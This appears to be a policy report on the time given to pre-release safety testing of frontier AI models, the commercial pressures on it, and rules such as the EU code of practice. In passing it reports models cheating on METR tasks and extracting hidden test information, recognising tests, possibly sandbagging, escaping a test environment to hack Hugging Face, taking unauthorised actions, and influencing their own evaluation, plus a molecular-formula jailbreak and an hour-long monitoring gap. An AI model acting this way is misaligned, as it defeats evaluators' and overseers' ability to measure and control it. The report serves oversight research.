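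The next step is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. Without this step, a low score might only mean that the model couldn't open a file.

The main test uses a larger, separate set of tasks. The model attempts each task six times, about 1,000 runs in total. In theory these take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because its software breaks or a task turns out to be faulty.

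Staff then check the results. AI models and keyword searches flag runs in which the tested model may have cheated, for example by exploiting a bug in the test, and staff look for more by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and correct the scores. They also check whether the tested model had enough tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, since a model that ran out might have finished the task with more.

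The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks for a single measurement using tasks METR had already built, and only a day of that is spent running the evaluation. If staff notice odd behaviour, they need further experiments to explain it. They also have to write a report, which the developer may want to review.

### A simple model of evaluation time

A formula can show roughly how these steps add up:

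T = s + k(r + a) + w

The total time for an evaluation is T = s + k(r + a) + w, where s is set-up time, k is the number of test-and-improve cycles, r and a are the running and analysis time in each cycle, and w is the time for writing up. Suppose, for illustration, that set-up takes one working day, each cycle takes one day to run and one to analyse, and writing up takes two days. Five working days then allow one cycle, and twenty allow eight with a day to spare. Four times as many days allow eight times as many cycles because set-up and writing up take three days in either case.

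The next table keeps the other figures the same and changes only the running time. It counts complete cycles.

| Running time per cycle | 5 working days | 20 working days | 60 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2 | 17 | 57 |
| 1 day | 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 3 days | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| 5 days | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 10 days | 0 | 1 | 5 |

If the runs take three days, a one-week evaluation is too short for even one full cycle. The evaluator would have to shorten the analysis, write less or stop the runs early.

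Runs of this length are becoming more plausible as models take on longer tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), AI agents could already complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. An agent working at four times human speed would take 50 hours, or just over two days of continuous work, to complete a task that takes a person 200 hours.

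More computing power shortens running time only up to a point. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 runs of two hours each. Fifty copies of the model would finish them in 40 hours, and 1,000 copies would finish them in two hours. But a single 50-hour run takes 50 hours however many copies run at the same time. Elicitation has a similar limit, because staff need the results of one attempt before they can decide what to change in the next.

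The formula is too strict in one way, since staff can start reading results while other runs continue, and runs can continue over a weekend. It is too generous in another because it assumes that the developer supplies one working model and answers questions at once. METR published a log of its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that shows how much can change during an evaluation:

| November 2025 | Event |
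|---|---|
| 4th | METR gained access to an early checkpoint |
| 5th | METR gained access to the model's reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions |
| 7th | OpenAI supplied another checkpoint |
| 10th | OpenAI answered the most important questions |
| 11th | OpenAI confirmed that the checkpoint from the 7th was final |
| 12th | OpenAI warned of a bug that might have affected results and advised METR to rerun its tests |
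| 14th | METR sent OpenAI a draft report |

Everything in METR's published report dates from after the warning about the bug, except results labeled as coming from an early checkpoint. METR therefore had two days to produce new results for its draft, and a week before OpenAI released the model. More computing power would have helped with the reruns but would not have shortened the five-day wait for OpenAI's answers.

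### Findings limited by time

After testing o3 in early 2025, METR said that it had used only simple scaffolds in a relatively short time and that it expected more elicitation to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch. Its published scores for o3 were therefore closer to a minimum than to a measure of the model's full ability.

The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also lists unfinished work. METR compared its own scaffold with two others but couldn't run them all on exactly the same tasks, which it blamed on its infrastructure. Extra days would have helped the comparison only if staff could also have fixed the infrastructure. METR also checked 81 transcripts with visible reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. It found none but called the sample very limited, and it hoped to examine the reasoning from all its main tests in future evaluations.

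Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6 is a clearer case of time limiting the findings. Preliminary tests found no egregious misbehaviour by the model, but its output often mentioned that it was being tested. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so the good behaviour was weak evidence. Apollo believed that learning much more would require substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a joint summary, Apollo and Anthropic caution readers against treating the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

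AISI did report findings on the same model after three working days. It tested whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research and found no instances. But AISI tried only a limited number of scenarios, and it cautioned that a model might sabotage research very rarely, or only when confident of escaping notice. AISI also found that the model was good at recognising tests. Given one real conversation and one simulated one, Opus 4.6 identified the simulation 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

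AISI saw the model mention being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from about 11 per cent for two earlier Claude models, whereas Apollo reported high levels of such remarks. The results may differ because AISI and Apollo used different scenarios or checkpoints. Explaining the difference would have taken another round of experiments, and the model was released less than two weeks after Apollo first had access.

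Apollo might have needed access to the model's internal workings as well as more time. Anthropic also studied the problem by inhibiting the model's internal representations of being tested and rerunning its behavioural audits, which an outside evaluator could not do without that access.

One tester claimed that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. This is weaker evidence that testers find less when they have less time, because the discovery may not have needed two months of work. The testers may have tried the right experiment late.

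### Questions that more days would not settle

Extra days of running tests would not have resolved METR's main difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested on its usual scaffold. In some cases it extracted hidden information about the tests it had to pass. METR got very different time horizons depending on how it scored these attempts:

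| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | – |

METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It judged the model's ability partly from other test scores that OpenAI shared and from the long-term trend. Repeating the same tasks might have narrowed the intervals, but METR would still have had to decide how to treat a run in which the model found a forbidden shortcut.

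METR was also running short of suitable tasks. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To build longer ones, it has to find out how long they take people, usually by paying skilled professionals to attempt them. A 40-hour task occupies each of them for a working week. METR can do this between evaluations, but would struggle to do it during a short one.

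METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see. If a later model appeared to cheat less, the developer might have corrected its behaviour or might have accidentally taught it to avoid detection. METR wrote that evaluators cannot distinguish these possibilities in an ordinary pre-release evaluation because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

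### Trials with human participants

Studies of how people use a model are the hardest to fit into a short schedule, because people learn slowly and some of the work can't be sped up. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. The trial tested whether AI models helped beginners carry out laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

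The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks and could make as many attempts as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

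The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 and consisted of 39 four-hour sessions. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a combined total of about 22,600 hours.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for cell culture came close. In that task the group with AI also succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have helped modestly or not at all, but a very large benefit was unlikely.

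Even after eight weeks, the trial's main question remained partly open. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need larger pilots or may need to give participants more time.

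Under the illustrative formula, a trial with 39 days of sessions would take 43 working days, even with one day each for set-up and analysis. Holding two sessions a day would cut the session time to about 20 days. But participants had to keep cells growing through three successive transfers to new containers, and longer working hours don't make cells grow faster. Recruiting more people would make the result more precise but wouldn't produce it sooner.

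The models also changed during the trial, as participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

Written exercises can provide human evidence sooner because nobody has to wait for cells to grow. In a trial for Opus 4.6, Anthropic assessed experimental protocols that people produced with the model's help and found that they still contained critical errors. But performance on paper may not carry over to the laboratory. Models that did very well on written biology tests gave the beginners in the Hong trial only modest help at best, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

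### Alternatives to a longer window

Developers who want to release quickly can argue that evaluators should use their time better instead of asking for more. Their strongest evidence comes from automation. METR had an AI monitor check 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, so staff had to read only 7 per cent of the runs, and they confirmed cheating in 14. In a separate test, the monitor had caught 95 per cent of known examples.

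Anthropic has also automated much of the test-and-improve cycle. In one audit of Opus 4.6, it launched 20 AI agents at once to look for bad behaviour, had a model propose 20 new lines of investigation based on the findings, and repeated this about 50 times. A human team could not have analysed 50 rounds of results in a few days. The audit found, for example, that Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for help making illegal drugs but sometimes complied when the requests used molecular formulas.

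Automated review works best on behaviour that evaluators already know to look for. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a filter that selected runs with suspiciously high scores. When staff read every run in three groups of tasks, they found far more cheating than the filter had, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced high scores.

Automation can also compromise the independence of a test. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluations of the model itself and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this role to influence its own assessment, and that hurried staff might accept code they didn't fully understand. It considered the risk small for Opus 4.6 because it had found no sign of dangerous hidden goals. That reasoning is somewhat circular, since some of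 the evidence came from evaluations the model had helped to debug.

Developers can start testing earlier instead. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 4.6 during training, including helpful-only versions. Some did better on biology and others on hacking or independent work, so Anthropic based its final capability assessment on the scores from all of them. This spreads the work over a longer period and can reveal abilities that the final checkpoint shows less clearly. Outside evaluators can do the same only if the developer gives them access during training, and the final safeguards can't be tested until they are built.

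An evaluator can also rely on its earlier work. METR had already concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose the risks it was studying, so it only had to establish that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a small improvement. The model's time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, supported this. But METR also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, including that OpenAI had told it about any technique known to drastically improve the model's performance. If an assurance like that were wrong, the evaluator might mistake a large advance for a small one.

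Testing can also continue after a limited release, as OpenAI planned for the preview of GPT-5.6. The developer can still fix problems before most people have the model, although the first users are already exposed to any danger. This doesn't work if the developer publishes the model's weights, because it can't recall the copies.

METR favours assessing companies at regular intervals. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. The companies provided their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them hard to shut down. METR ran a second exercise from August to October, according to its *How we recommend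 assessing risks of loss of control*.

This arrangement removes the pressure of a launch date, but it takes time. METR published the first report in May, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended. The exercise also depended on the companies' consent, because any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its confidential information. A periodic assessment can miss a model that a company finishes and releases between rounds, so it doesn't replace all testing before release.

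### Do longer windows find more?

There is little direct evidence on how much more a longer evaluation reveals. Charnock and colleagues argue that extra time reduces both missed dangers and false alarms, but they don't measure the effect. A good experiment would give similar teams the same model for different periods and compare their findings, but none of the published evaluations described here did that.

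The indirect evidence suggests that additional work sometimes changes a result greatly and sometimes hardly at all. On one of Anthropic's tests, an experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance. METR tried two alternative scaffolds with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and both seemed to do worse than METR's own. METR gave the model 32 million tokens per attempt but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, so longer runs alone would probably have added little.

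Checking tasks and transcripts made a moderate difference to the results. METR judged seven tasks faulty or unclear, and excluding them raised the estimated time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes but didn't alter METR's conclusion about risk. Anthropic kept improving its detection of cheating for a month after it released Opus 4.6, and none of the corrections changed a score by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

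A longer evaluation can occasionally lead to an important discovery even if the average gain is small. Suppose each test-and-improve cycle has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a dangerous ability. With one day of running in each cycle, a five-day evaluation would find it 10 per cent of the time, a 20-day evaluation 57 per cent of the time and a 60-day evaluation 95 per cent of the time. The gain from extra time would be smaller if most discoveries came early, and there would be none if the evaluators never thought of the right test.

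Evaluators could improve this evidence with little effort by recording the day they made each finding. If they made nearly all the serious findings in the first week, a longer window would be hard to justify on these grounds. If they were still finding serious problems on the last day, they probably stopped too soon.

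## What pushes AI companies to shorten testing, and what holds them back?

AI companies risk losing revenue, customers and research time while they hold back a finished model for testing, and in most countries nobody can make them wait. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed work in 2026 at their own expense. Each company decided for itself what to delay and for how long.

### What a company gains by moving early

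Leading developers are so close together that one can lose its lead through a short delay. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

Customers can act on such a change quickly. A business that uses a model over the internet can often switch to a competitor's by changing a few lines of code, although switching takes more work if the business has built its working methods around one model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described both companies as trying to show concern for safety without slowing down so much that customers left for a more capable model.

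Both companies were also reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Investors who pay that much expect fast growth, but it's hard to connect their expectations to any particular test. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press, and Amodei announced a costly delay eleven days later.

A company can also use a new model in its own research, often before releasing it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. This measures effort rather than results, and a person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. But if a new model improves the agents, each week without it slows work on the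 next one. Longer testing before public release does not reduce this incentive unless it also delays internal deployment. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before using a model in capabilities research is meant to create such a delay.

Frequent launches leave less time for slow tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, says OpenAI can now release better models more often and so needs tests that keep up. Every model the policy covers goes through automated evaluations. OpenAI adds slower tests, such as laboratory studies and outside evaluations, only if it thinks a release warrants them.

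### The race argument

A developer bears the full cost of waiting but only part of the harm from haste. Suppose that waiting would cost it C and lower the chance of a disaster by p. The disaster would do harm H, of which the developer would bear a fraction f. The developer gains by launching early whenever

C > f × p × H

Suppose, using invented figures, that delaying a launch costs a developer $200 million and lowers the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point. The delay prevents $500 million of expected harm, so it benefits society overall, leaving aside what users lose by getting the model later. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, the delay saves it just $50 million in expected losses, and it does better by launching without waiting.

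Competition can make companies rush even when a disaster would ruin everyone, including the company responsible. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins, and the winner's s is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing to a rival.

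When the teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth s(1 − e), so it prefers to overtake only if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level up to Δ/e and still win. At that maximum, the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, or zero if Δ is at least e.

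| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster, e = 0.25 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

More competitors make the race more dangerous because they tend to narrow the leader's advantage. If teams' capabilities are distributed at random across a range, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. *Racing to the precipice* also finds that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win.

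These results depend on the strong assumptions that one team wins everything, each team chooses its level of safety only once, and every cut in safety brings victory closer. In reality, several companies sell frontier models at the same time and launch new ones every few months, so each can respond to how the others behaved last time. Extra testing may also add little delay if evaluators can test the model while the developer finishes other work.

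### Reputation, liability and customers

A reputation for caution can help a company attract staff and customers. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices push others to copy them. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers.

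This is Amodei's own account of a strategy he designed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. His larger objections are that Anthropic must race toward more powerful AI to lead by example, which makes others race too, and that even its best practices fall well short of what is needed. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

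Legal liability increases f, the share of the harm that falls on the developer. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. He and Mowshowitz agree that liability isn't enough by itself. One reason is that a company cannot pay out more than it owns. If a disaster did ten times as much damage as the company was worth, the company would bear at most a tenth of it.

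Business customers have reasons to want both caution and speed. A bank that lets an AI agent into its systems will want to know how the developer tested it. But customers also rely on predictable release schedules to plan their own work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Safeguards can also annoy them. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attributed its 2026 delays to customers' demands.

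### The GPT-4o launch

The best-known case of a launch date limiting the time for safety tests is GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush a new testing process to meet a launch date the company's leaders had set. One person said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had nine days for the tests and worked 20-hour days.

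OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible told the Post that staff had squeezed the tests into one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but that the company was rethinking its approach.

The week covered only OpenAI's own tests for catastrophic risks, while outside red-teamers had about ten weeks with versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI says its staff ran every test they had planned. But they had less time to check the results and follow up anything odd, and a list of completed tests would not show that. In the 2025 Financial Times investigation, some testers described having only days, which suggests that the problem continued after this launch.

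### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's safety policy allows the company to relax its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor. When it announced the policy in April 2025, OpenAI wrote, "If another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards ..." Fortune (2025) reported that the sentence drew criticism.

The policy allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming what the other developer has done. OpenAI must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

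The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but the limit depends on the least careful company. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten and OpenAI required a nine. If a rival released a dangerous model with a four, OpenAI could drop to a five. If another then released one with a two, OpenAI could drop to a three. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because once one dangerous model is on the market, a second may seem to add little risk.

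The clause covers safeguards and doesn't mention test length. OpenAI didn't invoke the clause in its accounts of Astra's development in August and September 2026, which describe stronger safeguards.

The April 2025 version still appears to be in force. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach in May, when it published a separate document on legal compliance. The company was rewriting it in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but OpenAI's list of safety publications from 7 October to 9 November contains no new version.

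In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't put the required protections in place first. It now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

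Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, saying that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It has since revised the framework. In early 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

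### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI then paused some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several measures of different lengths, though news reports often call this a two-week pause.

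OpenAI first stopped all work on its research computers in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued in the meantime.

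OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring system needed roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitored. OpenAI slowed down partly because of the attack and partly because it had concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety policy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

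The policy arguably required more than OpenAI did. It requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI continued some work on Astra under its strictest controls, and it could argue that those controls were the required safeguards. But OpenAI also said in the policy that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On 18 August the company was still promising the update, and two weeks later it assessed Astra using the 2025 definition of Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model on 3 September. The policy therefore seems to have influenced OpenAI without tightly constraining it.

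### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by AISI. In mid-August, according to Axios, the company had said that it wouldn't be required to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. It disclosed the training pause about two weeks later. Both statements can be true, since a company may pause voluntarily.

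News reports disagreed about the delays that Amodei announced on 30 November. Johnson described a six-week delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a delay to training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in releases. Amodei's essay describes three separate delays:

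| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | What it wanted to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Security of the model's weights, and its alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Classifiers, which detect attempts to misuse a model |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While it continued testing | Monitoring and controls |

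The six weeks apply to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so the delay affects a model that doesn't yet exist. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei also writes that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Johnson's account combined this delay with the other two, but only the limit on internal deployment clearly gave Anthropic more time to test a finished model.

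A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out from the essay. But Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from training and related work to alignment, security and safeguards, which would be a large change to make just to disguise a routine gap. Amodei says smaller-scale research will continue and recover some of the lost time, though far from all.

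Employees may have made such delays easier. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, and some in the industry credited the letter for the summer pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

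### How the incentives differ from aviation's

The 737 MAX showed that Boeing's managers have wanted early dates as much as any AI company's, but they can't approve their own aircraft. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to release a model. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for revenue, can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Governments have occasionally intervened, as the United States did with two launches in 2026, but a developer can't count on them to hold back its rivals.

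Aviation regulators apply the same rules to competing manufacturers. If the FAA requires a test of Boeing, Airbus can't gain an advantage by skipping it, though either company may still lose business by finishing late. An AI company that adds a month of testing has no assurance that its competitors will have to do the same.

Delay is expensive in both industries, but Boeing has kept most of its 777X customers through years of delay. An airline that switches manufacturers has to wait for its new aircraft to be built, then retrain pilots and mechanics. Many of an AI company's customers could leave within days of a rival's launch. A delay of a few weeks may therefore put a larger share of the business at risk for an AI company than for an aircraft manufacturer, even if it costs the AI company less money.

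AI companies can correct most mistakes much faster than aircraft makers can. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA didn't let it carry passengers again until November 2020. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing access to an internal model after staff noticed unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed. It then wrote new evaluations based on that behaviour. A company that runs a model on its own computers can do the same after release, which is a reasonable argument for less testing beforehand when faults appear gradually and do little damage.

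The same ease of correction tempts companies to launch with tests unfinished, but it doesn't help when the harm is fast or permanent. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before there was a product to withdraw. Under OpenAI's later monitoring rules, the system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to stop the work. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after its first suspicious act, even if the system detected it immediately.

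## Which rules and agreements set a time for AI evaluation?

No major law in Europe or the United States sets a minimum time for testing a frontier model before release. A guideline in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest, suggesting at least 20 business days for most evaluations. AEF-1, a standard for external evaluators, uses the same figure for substantially new systems. President Trump's June 2026 executive order sets a maximum of 30 days. Laws in California, New York and Illinois set deadlines for reports rather than tests, and China limits how long its regulator may take to process a company's filing.

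| Rule or agreement | Who is bound | Time | Minimum or limit | When the clock starts | If tests are unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | 20 business days, as an example | Flexible minimum | Not specified | The developer must allow for the uncertainty, then decides |
| AEF-1 | No developer by law | 20 business days, often, for substantially new systems | Flexible minimum | Not specified | No legal effect |
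| US executive order | Developers that volunteer | Up to 30 days | Limit | When the government gets access | The developer may release |
| CAISI agreements | Companies that sign | None published | – | – | The developer decides |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Large frontier developers | No testing time | – | – | Release doesn't depend on a set testing period |
| Chinese filing rules | Providers of AI services that could sway public opinion | 30 working days | Limit on the regulator | When the file is complete | The regulator can refuse the filing |

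### The European guideline

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, which are dangers large enough to affect public health, safety or society as a whole. The Act does not say how long the tests should last. The figure of 20 business days comes from the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers that sign the chapter must always consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and mass manipulation.

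Under Appendix 3.4, a developer must give its evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. As an example, the appendix suggests that at least 20 business days will suit most risks and methods. Under Appendix 3.5, the developer must also give external evaluators enough time.

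Because the figure of 20 business days is only an example, a developer can argue that a quick, familiar test needs less time. The same flexibility could also allow more time for a longer test. The Hong trial of laboratory beginners, for example, needed 39 days of sessions, so 20 business days would have been too short.

The code doesn't specify when the 20 days begin. Evaluators can design some tests before they have the model, so a developer might count from the start of that design work, even if the evaluators had the model for only the last five days. Counting this way would be hard to reconcile with the separate duty to give evaluators adequate access, but the text doesn't expressly rule it out.

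Twenty business days take four calendar weeks if there are no public holidays. For a release on Monday 5 October 2026, for example, the work would have to start by Monday 7 September. Teams can study several risks at once, so testing a model for four risks doesn't have to take 16 weeks.

### Unfinished tests and exceptions

A developer that has signed the code may release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for weaknesses in its assessment, such as tests that did not reveal the model's full ability. A developer whose evaluation ran out of time should therefore be more cautious. But the developer makes that judgement itself, and may decide after three days of testing that the margin is wide enough.

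The guideline also applies late, since the full assessment only has to be done before the model goes on the market. During development, the code allows lighter tests, such as automated ones, that don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3. The developer must still find the risks acceptable before using the model, but it could deploy the model internally for some time before anyone had to spend 20 business days on an evaluation.

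A developer needs no external evaluators if its new model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The new model must score no higher than the old one on simple benchmarks, although the developer may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other change that would make harm more likely. This exemption resembles the treatment of derivative aircraft, except that the developer decides whether the two models are similar enough.

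The earlier model may not have had a thorough evaluation either. Any model released before the code was published can be used for comparison if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The code also excuses a developer that searches early but cannot find a qualified external evaluator, though the developer must then treat the lack of outside testing as a source of uncertainty. The search could be, for example, a public call that stays open for 20 business days, separate from the testing time. A very demanding definition of "qualified" would make this exception easier to use. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, has held a workshop on the definition and published the results in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

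The AI Office should eventually learn how long evaluators had, but possibly not until three weeks after a model's release. A developer must send it a report on each model by the time of release, including a description of the access and other resources that evaluators received. But if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version without delay. The interim version must explain why the developer went ahead with the release, but it doesn't have to describe the evaluators' resources.

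### Legal weight and enforcement

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

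Following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act, and a ten-day evaluation would not automatically break the law. The AI Office could use the 20 business days as a benchmark for adequate testing, but to fine a developer it would probably have to show that the evaluation fell short of what the Act itself requires.

The Commission could not enforce these obligations until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations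 for providers* (2026).

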